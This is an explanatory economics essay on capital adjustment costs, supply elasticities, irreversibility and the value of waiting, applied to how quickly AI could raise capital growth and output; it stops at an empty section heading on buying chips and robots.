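# Capital adjustment costs and the speed of AI-driven industrial transformation

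## What it takes to turn a new technology into output

Capital adjustment costs are the costs of changing an economy's stock of buildings, machines, chips and other durable assets, beyond the normal price of the new assets. A firm that doubles its factory space in a year pays for the space, but it also pays overtime to builders, loses production while crews move the machines, and spends months training people to run them. Economists use these costs to explain why investment responds slowly to new opportunities. They matter for AI because developers can copy a finished model onto any suitable chip, so software spreads far more easily than most of the things it might help to make, such as power stations.

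By late 2026 AI systems had been improving very fast for several years, but US output per hour had grown at about its usual pace. Output per hour, also called labour productivity, is the inflation-adjusted value of goods and services produced per hour worked. It rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On a nearly identical measure, it grew by an average of 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Total Factor Productivity*, 2026).

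Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to support firm conclusions. Quartz (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026, while Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported 3.6% for the third. In manufacturing, the third-quarter rate was only 0.3%. A strong quarter is also not clear evidence of AI's effect. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics linked the recent strength to solid output, weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force.

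Money is certainly going in. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, at 37.4%, as Wiseman reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). GDP as a whole grew at a 4.3% rate on the revised estimate that Brown covered in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But a data centre adds to GDP while builders are putting it up, before anyone has used it. An AI investment boom can therefore lift growth for a while without AI having changed how anything else gets made. (The productivity release of 5 November predates the GDP revision, so later releases may raise it. An extra 0.9 points on one quarter's annual rate adds only about a quarter of a point to the change over a year.)

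### Stocks, flows and doubling times

The capital stock is the amount of capital that exists at a given moment. Investment is the amount added to it each year. Depreciation is the part of the stock that wears out or goes out of date each year, so the stock grows only when investment exceeds depreciation. The capital-output ratio is the value of the stock divided by a year's output. A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year, and a doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate.

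These quantities fit together in one line:

growth rate of capital = (share of output invested ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation rate

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same equation to model capital that reproduces itself. In their notation, the yearly change in capital is *sAK − dK*, where *K* is capital, *s* is the saving rate, *d* is the depreciation rate and *A* is the output that a unit of capital yields in a year, or the inverse of the capital-output ratio.

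Suppose an economy has a capital stock worth 300 and a yearly output of 100, a ratio of 3. Depreciation of 5% destroys 15 a year. If people invest 20% of output, they add 20, so the stock grows by 5, or about 1.7%. At that pace it doubles in 42 years. If they invest all their output, they add 100, so the stock grows by 85, or about 28%, and doubles in roughly two and a half years.

These round numbers are close to the actual US figures. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) puts the country's fixed assets at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025, and yearly GDP is a little over $30 trillion. Private depreciation was about $4.2 trillion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Consumption of fixed capital* (2026). That is 6% of the $70.3 trillion of private fixed assets at the end of 2024 reported in the Bureau's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced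 Assets* (2025).

The 28% is a generous upper limit for an economy with those proportions. No society invests all its output, because people need to consume some of it to live. The calculation also assumes that all output could be turned into capital goods, but medical treatment and restaurant meals can't be used to build a steelworks. To invest close to 100% of its output, an economy would first have to move its workers and buildings into making capital goods, which would itself take investment and time.

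### What would let capital grow faster

Different inputs to the same formula give very different speeds.

| Share of output invested | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation | Growth of capital per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 5% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 40% | 3 | 5% | 8.3% | 8.3 years |
| 100% | 3 | 5% | 28.3% | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 1.5 | 5% | 61.7% | 1.1 years |
| 100% | 1.5 | 15% | 51.7% | 1.3 years |
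| 100% | 1 | 15% | 85% | 0.8 years |

The doubling times assume that new capital starts producing immediately and that its output goes straight into more capital. If each year's additions stand idle until the next year begins, the doubling time in the third row rises from 2.4 to 2.8 years.

An economy can lower its capital-output ratio by making different goods. The Federal Reserve counts $76.7 trillion of structures in the American capital stock and only $11.3 trillion of equipment. Households and nonprofit organisations own more than a third of the total stock, mostly as housing, which is useful but does not help to build more housing. If investors put their money into machine tools, mines and power plants instead, the stock that mattered for expansion would be much smaller relative to its output. It would also wear out sooner. The Federal Reserve's *All Domestic Sectors; Consumption of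 Fixed Capital, Structures, Transactions* (2026) puts depreciation of structures at about $1.8 trillion in 2025, which is roughly 2.4% of their value. Machines and chips lose value several times faster. This is why some rows use 15% depreciation, though that rate is only an illustration.

Owners can also run their existing equipment for more hours. A plant that works one eight-hour shift on weekdays is in use for 40 of the week's 168 hours. Running it around the clock would yield up to four times as much output, minus losses from maintenance and faster wear. Many chip plants and refineries already do this, so the gain would come from other industries, mostly those where people's working hours determine operating hours.

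The biggest change would come if production stopped needing workers. The worked example relied on the unstated assumption that output rises in proportion to capital. Today output rises more slowly than capital because each new machine needs someone to operate, supply or repair it. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of income, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce and technology raises output by only 26%. The capital-output ratio rises from 3 to about 4.8, and the growth rate with all output invested falls from 28% to 16%. A second doubling lowers the growth rate to about 8%.

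Trammell and Korinek therefore focus on whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In their simplest case, machines can do everything a worker can, *A* becomes the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and capital no longer has diminishing returns. Output then grows exponentially if *A* is fixed, and the growth rate keeps rising if better technology keeps raising *A*. They find that automating production is enough to accelerate growth dramatically, whereas automating research speeds up this change but may not cause it alone.

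A fixed supply of land slows this process without stopping it if land's share of income is small. Natural resources are the usual objection, but Trammell and Korinek reply that they earn less than 5% of income. They work through a case in which land's share is 5% and machines take over everything else. Steady growth is then 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. The result still requires *A* to be comfortably larger than depreciation, and *A* depends on factories and mines as much as on AI.

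### Technology and measured growth

Output can grow without more capital or labour if people find better ways of using both. Total factor productivity is output divided by a combined index of capital and labour, so its growth measures the output growth that the two inputs do not account for. This includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between industries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that total factor productivity in private nonfarm business rose 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.9% a year since 1987.

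The same release breaks down labour productivity growth by source. Of the 2.2% rise in 2025, total factor productivity accounts for 0.8 points, more capital per hour worked for 0.9 and a more skilled and experienced workforce for 0.4 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Capital input grew 2.7% in both 2024 and 2025. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from 2023, research scientist Tamay Besiroglu says the computation used to train AI systems had doubled about every six months over the previous decade. Yet in 2024, the latest year with detail by type of asset, information processing equipment supplied just 0.3 points of the growth in capital input, so the fastest-growing kind of capital was still a small part of the total.

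AI is often called a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Electricity and the computer are standard examples. Besiroglu's opponent in the debate, the economist Matt Clancy, points out that such technologies transformed material life but are nearly invisible on a chart of US growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century.

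Clancy borrows an explanation from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of the workforce to help with the rest. But invention also gets harder each year, so every task needs 1% more hours. These effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% however much automation accumulates. Growth can rise only if automation goes much faster or covers every task.

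Besiroglu thinks AI could do either. He argues that earlier machines automated small segments of production and needed expensive, synchronised changes across the economy before they brought benefits, whereas an AI that can do whatever a person can do would need fewer changes to existing processes. That seems right for much office work, but less obviously so for a warehouse or a building site, where the AI needs a body that someone has to manufacture.

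### Frictions, takeoff speed and warning time

The formula above lets any amount of output become working capital immediately and at a constant price. Real investment differs in four ways:

- Installing capital faster usually costs more per unit, as builders and suppliers run short.
- Much of the spending is irreversible, so firms that are unsure of demand have a reason to wait.
- A plant yields nothing during its construction lag, the time between committing the money and getting output.
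- New equipment often disappoints until a firm has built up intangible capital, such as software, trained staff and redesigned work.

These frictions affect *takeoff speed*, a term used in debates about AI for how quickly the world moves from AI of roughly human ability to something far beyond it. People use the term in two senses. Capability takeoff is the move from human-level AI to AI that is much more able. Economic takeoff is the rise in growth from a few per cent a year to something like the rates in the lower rows of the table. Capability might improve quickly while factories change slowly, because researchers can improve an AI system on chips that are already installed. The frictions affect economic takeoff most directly, but they also affect capability takeoff whenever progress there needs more chips and electricity.

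*Warning time* is the interval between the first clear evidence that highly capable AI systems exist or are near and their widespread use in production. If such evidence appeared in 2030 and the systems were running much of industry by 2037, the warning time would be seven years. Slow capital adjustment lengthens it, other things being equal. A capability takeoff that nobody outside a laboratory notices shortens it, because the interval starts later.

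Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Many economists expect AI to add a little to yearly growth, as earlier technologies did. Some researchers expect output to double about once a year after full automation, when machines can do every production task that people now do. Clancy and Besiroglu fall between these views. Clancy saw a 10% to 20% chance, and Besiroglu a 65% chance, that growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more once AI does the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy noted that ten years of 20% annual growth would bring about 90 years of ordinary progress.

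Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year at "about even" for this century. This estimate requires both events to happen, while Besiroglu's 65% assumed the automation. In one of their models, growth passes 30% if society saves a fifth of its output and an AI system that replaces one average worker costs about $15,000 to build. That figure covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, which many jobs would require.

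They also tested whether delays in investment would undermine the result. When they spread the effect of each year's investment over the following few years, predicted growth fell only slightly. But in this test, the price of a new machine stayed the same no matter how many people wanted one at once.

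## Why installing capital faster costs more

Firms spread large expansions over years, and economists attribute part of the delay to costs that rise with the speed of expansion. If a machine's price stayed the same no matter how many people wanted one at once, firms would buy all the capital they wanted as soon as owning more became profitable.

Edith Penrose described one such cost in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Experienced managers have to recruit and train new ones, which leaves them less time to run the business. A firm may therefore have no natural limit on its size but still be limited in how much it can grow in a given year. Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz included a cost of expanding quickly in a mathematical model in 1963, and Robert Lucas worked out its implications for an entire industry's supply in 1967.

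James Tobin argued in 1969 that firms should invest more when investors value their capital at more than it would cost to replace. The ratio of market value to replacement cost is now called Tobin's q. In *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q*, Hayashi (1981) connected this idea to adjustment costs by working out when the q measured from stock prices is also the right guide to investment for a firm that faces them.

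### The standard model

In the usual version, a firm that installs new capital pays

total cost = I + (a/2)(I/K)²K

*K* is the capital the firm already has, and *I* is the amount it installs this year. Each unit of capital has a price of 1, so the first term is the purchase cost. The second term is the adjustment cost. It depends on *I/K*, the year's investment as a share of the existing stock, and on *a*, which sets how much installing capital faster adds to the cost. If *a* is zero, the firm pays only the purchase price.

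Suppose a firm has 100 units of capital and *a* is 5. Installing 10 units in a year costs 10 for the equipment and 2.5 for the adjustment. Installing 20 costs 20 for the equipment and 10 for the adjustment. Doubling the speed quadruples the adjustment cost. Economists call such a cost convex because it rises more than proportionally with speed. If the firm spread the same 20 units over two years, it would pay only about 5 for adjustment.

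To find the best speed, the firm compares the cost of one more unit with its value. By differentiating the formula with respect to *I*, we get the cost of the last unit, 1 + *a*(*I/K*). Its value is *q*, the profit it should bring over its lifetime, discounted to today and divided by its purchase price. The firm keeps investing until the two are equal:

I/K = (q − 1)/a

If AI raised *q* from 1 to 1.5, perhaps by letting the same factory make more valuable goods, the firm would invest 50% of its capital stock a year when *a* is 1, 10% when *a* is 5, and 5% when *a* is 10. In all three cases, the last unit costs 1.5 times its purchase price to buy and install, because that is what it is worth to the firm. When *a* is higher, the firm reaches that point after installing less capital.

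These rates include the replacement of worn-out capital. With depreciation of 5%, the capital stock would grow by 45%, 5% or 0%. Some versions of the model apply the adjustment cost only to investment beyond replacement, so the stock grows by 50%, 10% or 5%. The boost also fades as diminishing returns to capital bring *q* back down, though *q* could stay high for much longer if machines did all the work.

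By the same formula, adjustment costs lower the 28% upper limit on yearly capital growth for an economy with a capital-output ratio of 3, because they use up output that could otherwise become new capital. The table repeats the calculation for an economy whose yearly output equals its capital stock and whose capital depreciates faster.

| Value of *a* | Capital growth, ratio of 3, 5% depreciation | Doubling time | Capital growth, ratio of 1, 15% depreciation | Doubling time |
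|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 2.4 years | 85% | 0.8 years |
| 1 | 24% | 2.9 years | 58% | 1.2 years |
| 5 | 17% | 4.2 years | 31% | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 13% | 5.5 years | 21% | 3.3 years |

Adjustment costs hurt the fastest-growing economy most. When *a* is 10, the economy in the right-hand columns spends 64% of its output on adjustment and only 36% on capital. The case for very fast growth therefore depends heavily on the size of *a* and on whether the formula still holds at such speeds.

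The model also leaves out fixed costs, and firms in it can undo an investment as smoothly as they made it, so they never gain by waiting to see what happens.

### Costs inside the firm and costs outside it

Internal adjustment costs, such as lost production and time spent on training, arise within the expanding firm. External adjustment costs come from the firm's suppliers. When many buyers want transformers or cranes in the same year, manufacturers run overtime, bring old equipment back into use and raise their prices.

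A single firm hardly notices the external costs, because its orders are too small to move the price of a crane. It can also avoid much of the internal cost by hiring technicians whom a rival has already trained, or by buying the rival and doubling its capital overnight. The economy as a whole can do neither. Buying an existing factory changes its owner but adds nothing to the capital stock, and if firms together need more technicians than exist, someone has to train them.

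In the model, a higher purchase price reduces investment. Suppose *a* is 5 and a unit of installed capital is worth 1.5. At a purchase price of 1, each firm invests 10% of its stock. If all firms try to do this at once and push the price up to 1.2, the gap between value and price shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, and each firm invests only 6%. Even with no internal costs, firms would stop adding orders once the price reached 1.5. An economist who found an *a* close to zero at one firm would therefore still know little about how fast all firms could expand at once.

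### Equipment prices in investment booms

The external cost depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, buyers who want 10% more equipment have to pay about 10% more for each machine. With an elasticity of 5, they pay about 2% more.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, used changes in US tax policy to estimate how the supply of capital goods responds to price. An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill, so it works like a discount paid by the government. Congress introduced the credit in 1962, changed it several times and abolished it in 1986, and the rate varied between types of equipment. Goolsbee found that a 10% credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7.0%, so suppliers captured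 about a third to two thirds of the benefit. The increase lasted several years, and workers in the equipment industries also earned more. He estimated a short-run supply elasticity of around 1.

That would make external costs large. It would also explain why earlier researchers found that firms responded so little to tax breaks, since much of the money would have gone into higher prices.

Later studies mostly contradict Goolsbee's finding. In *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment*, Whelan (1999) pointed out that Congress strengthened the credit in the mid-1970s, just as oil and raw materials became much more expensive, so equipment makers would have raised their prices anyway. Using data on 22 types of equipment, Whelan first found an effect close to Goolsbee's, but the credit's positive effect disappeared after he accounted for each industry's energy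 and material costs. In *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017) reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data, but it weakened when they used revised data or added more years. They found no reliable effect on prices, although a subsidy of one percentage point raised equipment purchases by roughly 2%.

Demand for machinery also surged for reasons unrelated to taxes. In *Estimating Machinery Supply Elasticities Using Output Price Booms*, Edgerton (2011) studied the 2000s, when high prices for houses, crops and oil raised demand for the machinery used to produce them. Compared with earlier trends, purchases of construction machinery rose by 44% while its price rose by about 5%. Purchases of farm machinery rose by 40% with an 8% price increase, and purchases of mining machinery rose by 75% with an increase of about 15%. Edgerton's combined estimate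 of the supply elasticity is at least 5.

On this evidence, American firms can buy a good deal more machinery without driving up its price much. But I'm less sure the result applies to an AI boom. The booms Edgerton studied began when the country was recovering from the 2001 recession and machinery purchases were at a low point, so suppliers probably had idle capacity. The booms also lasted four to seven years, which gave suppliers time to expand.

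Imports matter even more. House and colleagues show that imported equipment rose from less than 5% of US equipment investment in 1967 to more than 50% in 2015. They estimate that when the government subsidised investment, domestic production rose by only about half as much as purchases, with foreign factories making much of the rest. If firms everywhere tried to expand at once, they could not all rely on imports. Goolsbee's results are consistent with this, because the price increases he found were largest for equipment with little import competition or long order backlogs.

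### What firms and industries pay to adjust

Most attempts to measure *a* start from the relation between investment and *q*. If the model is right, plotting investment rates against *q* should give a straight line with a slope of 1/*a*. Early studies used the stock market to measure *q* and found very shallow slopes. A slope of 0.02, for example, would mean that *a* is 50, and that a rise in *q* from 1 to 1.5 leads a firm to invest 1% of its capital stock.

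Roberts (2003), in *Modeling Aggregate Investment*, converts the results into speeds of adjustment to make them easier to compare. The speed is the share of the gap between actual and desired capital that firms close in a year. The last column gives the time needed to close half the gap at that speed.

| Evidence | Share of gap closed per year | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies of the whole US economy | 1.5–4% | 17–46 years |
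| Individual firms, response to share prices | 2–5% | 14–34 years |
| Individual firms, response to output and sales | 14–36% | 1.6–4.6 years |
| Roberts's estimate for US equipment, response to output | about 25% | 2.4 years |

It is implausible that American firms take 46 years to get halfway to the capital stock they want. In *Investment, Interest Rates, and the Effects of Stabilization Policies*, Robert Hall (1977) already read the evidence as showing faster adjustment. He took early research on *q* to mean that an eighth of the long-run response of investment came in the first year. He thought the evidence as a whole favoured a quarter, though not overwhelmingly.

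Hall returned to the problem 27 years later in *Measuring Factor Adjustment Costs* (2004), with a method that did not use share prices. If adjusting is expensive, a firm will tolerate having too much or too little capital for a while rather than pay to correct it quickly. The size of these gaps and the time firms take to close them therefore indicate the adjustment cost. Using yearly data on broad US industries, Hall found relatively strong evidence against substantial adjustment costs, for labour as well as capital. He also checked whether the result could come from using yearly figures, from combining firms whose demand moved differently, or from assuming a smooth cost when firms really adjust in jumps, and judged the likely errors to be fairly small.

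*Investment Adjustment Costs* (Groth and Khan, 2010) uses the same data, for 18 manufacturing industries from 1949 to 2000, but measures the cost to firms of changing their yearly flow of investment. Under the standard formula, a firm that invests 20% of its capital stock every year pays a high adjustment cost every year. In Groth and Khan's version, a firm pays nothing while its investment stays level. Economists had put this cost into models of the whole economy because it helps the models reproduce the slow rise and fall of investment after a change in interest rates.

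Groth and Khan used oil price shocks and unexpected changes in military spending to identify changes in investment that the industries had not caused themselves. On average, a temporary 1% rise in the value of installed capital raised an industry's investment by about 15%. In five well-known models of the whole US economy, the same rise increases investment by between 0.17% and 1.82%, which implies much higher adjustment costs than the industry figures do.

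Estimates for individual industries vary widely around the average, from 1.1% in fabricated metals to 37.7% in instruments. The average is also uncertain, because the key coefficient, which measures how investment responds to the profitability of capital, was statistically significant in only five of the 18 industries and had the wrong sign in two. I take the study as good evidence that industries can change their investment faster than the large models assume, but not as a precise estimate of the cost.

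### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using share prices to estimate the value of new capital. A firm should compare the price of a new machine with the value it would add, which economists call marginal *q*. Share prices give average *q*, the value of everything the firm owns divided by the replacement cost of its capital. Hayashi showed that the two are equal if the firm can't influence the prices it faces and if doubling all its inputs, including its investment, would double both its output and its adjustment costs. A software company with a valuable brand and few buildings has a very high average *q*, but another building might add nothing to its profits. Share prices also swing with investors' moods. If managers sensibly ignore these swings, their investment will respond little to average *q*, and their adjustment costs will look enormous in a regression.

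Construction takes time as well. In *Gestation Lags and the Relationship Between Investment and Q in Regressions*, Millar (2005) points out that a firm starting a plant today should care about the value of capital on the day the plant opens. Today's share price reflects the value of existing capital. Hall argued in 1977 that firms had already committed to most of a year's investment in earlier years and could no longer reverse those decisions. Researchers who ignore these delays may mistake them for high adjustment costs.

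How quickly firms adjust also depends on why they are investing. Roberts found that they react quickly when they need to produce more, but slowly when capital becomes cheaper. To produce more, they can often order more of the equipment they already use, but to take advantage of cheaper capital, they have to redesign production around more machines and fewer workers. He estimates that this change in the mix of machines and workers proceeds at about 20% a year, on top of the time needed to adjust the capital stock. AI could bring both kinds of change. A chip maker with a full order book needs more of the same plant, so the faster estimates seem a reasonable guide. A furniture maker replacing its workforce with robots would be closer to the slower case.

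Finally, economy-wide estimates imply larger costs than industry estimates, and economists don't fully know why. Groth and Khan tested several explanations. They first treated adjustment costs as the large models do, with part of investment spending lost before it becomes capital, but the average response rose only from 15% to 16%. They then applied their own method to data for the whole economy and got an even weaker response than the large models have. When they made all the industries share one set of parameters, the response fell by about half, so part of the gap may come from treating different industries as alike. But the response was still about four times the highest figure from the large models.

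One possible reason is that a single industry can draw builders and equipment away from other industries, but the whole economy cannot. Groth and Khan's tests do not show whether this is right. Groth and Khan include the price of equipment in the cost of owning capital, so if suppliers charge more in a boom, they count the increase as a higher price, not an adjustment cost. External costs could therefore be high even though their estimates are low.

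### From 3% growth to 50%

All these estimates come from an economy whose capital stock usually grew by a few per cent a year, while some forecasts of AI-driven growth require it to grow by 50% or 100% a year. The data can be used to estimate roughly how costs change when investment is a little above or below its normal level, but they contain almost no evidence about costs at ten or twenty times the normal speed.

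This limitation is stricter than it first appears because Groth and Khan removed long-run trends from their data, so their results rest on short-term fluctuations. They also note that they don't need to specify the full cost curve, because only its curvature at the normal level of investment affects their equations. Two curves could have the same curvature there and be very different far from that level.

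Economists usually choose the quadratic formula because it is simple and gives a linear rule for investment, but other curves are also convex. The table compares three curves. In each, when a firm invests 10% of its capital stock a year, adjustment costs add half the purchase price to the cost of the last unit.

| How the extra cost of the last unit rises with the investment rate | At 10% a year | At 50% a year | At 100% a year |
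|---|---|---|---|
| With its square root | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| In proportion (the standard model, *a* = 5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| With its square | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

At 100% a year, the extra cost of the last unit ranges from 1.6 to 50 times its purchase price, depending on the curve. Very fast growth is expensive but conceivable under the first curve if the new capital is productive enough, and infeasible under the third. Very precise data from normal years might just be enough to distinguish these curves, but the available estimates differ by a factor of ten, which is far too imprecise.

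As firms install capital faster, adjustment costs could climb steeply once suppliers hit a physical limit, such as the number of transformers that existing factories can make. They could also level off, because a firm that expected to double in size every year would use standard designs and keep permanent construction teams. Few firms do that today, because few need to. Anyone who includes these costs in a model of AI and growth, as the research group Epoch AI does in its GATE model, has to assume how they change at speeds that no national economy has reached.

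An economy that went from investing 20% of its output to investing all of it would need about five times as many capital goods each year. If Edgerton's supply elasticity of 5 held over that whole range, the price of those goods would rise by about 38%. With Goolsbee's elasticity of 1, it would rise fivefold. But the largest increase in quantity that Edgerton observed was 75%, for one type of machinery in a country that could import it, so the estimate may not hold for a fivefold increase.

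## Why firms wait before committing capital

Many factories spend almost nothing on equipment in one year and replace a large part of it in another. Under the convex costs of the standard model, a firm would instead do best to buy a little every year. Fixed costs explain much of the uneven spending, because they make one big change cheaper than several small ones. Firms also hold back because they can't recover all their money if a project disappoints.

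### Why plants invest in bursts

A fixed cost, which economists also call a non-convex cost, is the same whether a firm installs one machine or ten. Suppose a factory has to stop its production line for two weeks to replace any machine, and loses $1 million of output each time. Replacing ten machines one by one costs $10 million in lost output, but replacing them together costs $1 million. The manager will therefore keep some worn machines running until enough need replacing to justify a stoppage.

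Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, looked for this behaviour in the yearly records of about 7,000 large US factories that operated continuously from 1972 to 1988. The records cover sales and retirements of equipment as well as purchases. The average plant invested 12.2% of its capital stock a year, but few plants kept close to the average:

| What a plant did in a given year | Share of observations |
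|---|---|
| Changed its capital by less than 1% through buying and selling | 8.1% |
| Invested more than 20% of its capital stock | 18.6% |
| Sold or retired more than it bought | 10.4% |
| Cut its capital stock by more than 20% | 1.8% |

Investment bursts above 20% account for about half of all investment. A plant's investment in one year barely predicts its investment in the next, with a correlation of only 0.06.

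Cooper and Haltiwanger estimated three kinds of cost together. The first is a disruption cost, the share of a year's profits that a plant loses if it invests at all. The second is the convex cost from the standard model, with parameter *a*. The third is the gap between what a plant pays for capital and what it gets when it sells. For each set of cost values, they worked out a plant's most profitable decisions, simulated many plants making them, and compared the results with the real records. They chose the values that gave the closest match.

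A mix of convex and non-convex costs fitted best, because plants would invest steadily with convex costs alone and pause far too often with fixed costs alone. *Euler-Equation Estimation for Discrete Choice Models* (Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, 2010) uses round numbers close to the 2006 estimates: a plant loses 20% of its profits in a year when it invests, *a* is 0.2, and used capital sells for 98% of its purchase price.

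The same paper re-estimates the costs for two industries with a faster method, which works from the plants' individual decisions instead of summary statistics.

| Industry and estimate | Profits lost in a year of investment | Value of *a* | Resale price, share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles, 2006 | 32% | 0.05 | 81% |
| Motor vehicles, 2010 | 25% | 0.00 | 95% |
| Steel, 2006 | 30% | 0.02 | 95% |
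| Steel, 2010 | 12% | 0.00 | 97% |

Cooper and colleagues consider the two sets of results similar in kind, since both point to disruption and some irreversibility. But the new estimates of lost profits have standard errors of 38 and 31 percentage points, so on their own they can't rule out a disruption cost of zero. The low values of *a* are more consistent, and they are far below the values of 5 or 10 that would seriously slow an expanding economy.

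Disruption costs matter for the speed of an AI-driven expansion because they don't rise with the size of the investment. A plant that loses 20% of its profits whenever it invests will skip small upgrades but has little reason to stop at 20% growth if it could profitably grow by 60%. Because the cost is a share of current profits, it is also highest when business is good. A factory with a full order book may postpone its conversion to robots for that reason alone. These estimates leave out newly built plants and plants that closed, where much of an industrial transformation would take place.

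Bursts of investment at single plants partly cancel out in national figures because plants don't all invest in the same year, but they can still make the total response uneven. Caballero, Engel and Haltiwanger (1995), in *Plant-Level Adjustment and Aggregate Investment Dynamics*, used similar records to estimate the gap between the equipment each plant had and the amount it would hold if adjusting were free. Plants closed a larger share of large shortages than of small ones, and were more likely to leave an excess in place than a shortage. When the cost of capital changed, the short-run response was only 7% to 12% of the eventual one. If a 10% fall in that cost eventually led plants to hold 10% more equipment, which is about the average the study found, they would add roughly 1% at first.

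A modest improvement in industrial AI might therefore lead to little visible investment, while a large one could trigger investment at many plants at the same time. The timing would depend partly on how long those plants had already put off replacing equipment.

### Equipment that sells at a loss

A firm that can resell a machine for what it paid, less wear, takes little risk in buying it. If the resale price is much lower, the firm will buy less in good times for fear of having to sell later, and in bad times it will hold on to machines it no longer needs.

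*The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility* (Baley and Blanco, 2025) estimates the size and effect of the gap between capital's purchase and resale prices, using data on Chilean factories from 1980 to 2011. The odds that a plant's next adjustment would be a purchase were 3.3 times as high after a purchase as after a sale. In the paper's basic model, fixed costs alone would not produce this pattern, because a plant would return to the same ideal level of capital after either. With a price gap, a plant that buys stops at a lower level of capital than one that sells, so each is closer to the point where it would repeat its last move.

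They chose a gap of 12% because it best reproduced both the spread of investment rates and the way plants' capital drifted away from its ideal level. To measure persistence, they took a 1% change in productivity across the economy and added up the resulting deviations in capital, relative to productivity, until the deviations died away. The total was 1.93% with the gap and 0.92% without it, so irreversibility roughly doubled the persistence. The same measure calculated more directly from the plant data was 2.61%. A gap of 18% came closer to this figure but got the sources of the persistence wrong.

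Other researchers' estimates of the gap run from 2.5% to 72%. The highest comes from equipment sold by American aerospace plants that were closing, and Baley and Blanco suspect that forced sales exaggerate such figures. A survey of Swiss executives gave an average of 47%. General-purpose trucks should lose less on resale than a machine that makes parts for one aircraft, so a single figure for the whole economy hides large differences between types of equipment.

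The gap matters much less to a firm that never expects to sell. In an earlier version of the paper, Baley and Blanco (2024) show that it becomes irrelevant when either depreciation or productivity growth is extremely fast. The firm then always needs more capital, and any excess wears away or is outgrown without a sale. An AI boom with short-lived chips and rapidly growing demand would come closer to that case than Chilean manufacturing did. A power station that lasts 40 years would not, nor would any project whose owner seriously feared a collapse in demand.

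### The value of waiting

Pindyck points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms cannot reverse an investment but can usually delay it. Together, these facts change the ordinary rule that a firm should invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs.

Suppose a firm can build a factory for $100 million, either now or in a year. By next year, it will know whether the factory's future profits are worth $180 million or $60 million, with even odds. If the firm builds now, the expected $120 million is worth about $115 million today at a 4% interest rate, for a gain of $15 million plus whatever the factory earns in its first year. If it waits, it will build only if the profits turn out to be worth $180 million. That gives it an even chance of gaining $80 million, and the expected gain is worth about $38 million today. Waiting is better unless the factory would earn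 more than $23 million in the first year.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the problem for a firm that can wait as long as it likes while the project's value keeps changing. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later made the result famous in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In its simplest form, the cost *C* is fixed and the value *V* moves randomly by a typical percentage each year, called its volatility, *σ*. The firm should invest once *V* reaches

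V* = C × β/(β − 1)

where *β* is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the payout rate, the yearly return the firm gives up by not yet owning the project. The opportunity to invest is worth a constant times *V* to the power *β*. At the best moment to invest, this value must equal *V* − *C*, the firm's gain from investing. A small rise in *V* must also increase both by the same amount, or the firm could do better by investing slightly sooner or later. These two conditions give the rule.

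When the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%, a volatility of 20% makes *β* equal to 2, so a project must be worth at least twice its cost before the firm invests. At 40% volatility, *β* falls to 1.37 and the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost. McDonald and Siegel also found that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

The threshold falls quickly when delay is expensive. The last column of the table shows this by adding a constant risk that a rival will take the opportunity and leave the firm with nothing.

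| Yearly volatility | Payout rate of 4% | Payout rate of 10% | Payout rate of 4%, with a 20% yearly risk of losing the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A high threshold does not necessarily mean a long delay. If a project's value unexpectedly rose by 50% a year, it would go from equalling its cost to twice its cost in under two years, and to 3.7 times its cost in a little over three. In a stagnant market, it might never reach the threshold. The main practical difficulty is estimating volatility, because an investor in a new kind of data centre or robot factory has only a few years of history to use.

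### When to buy chips and robots

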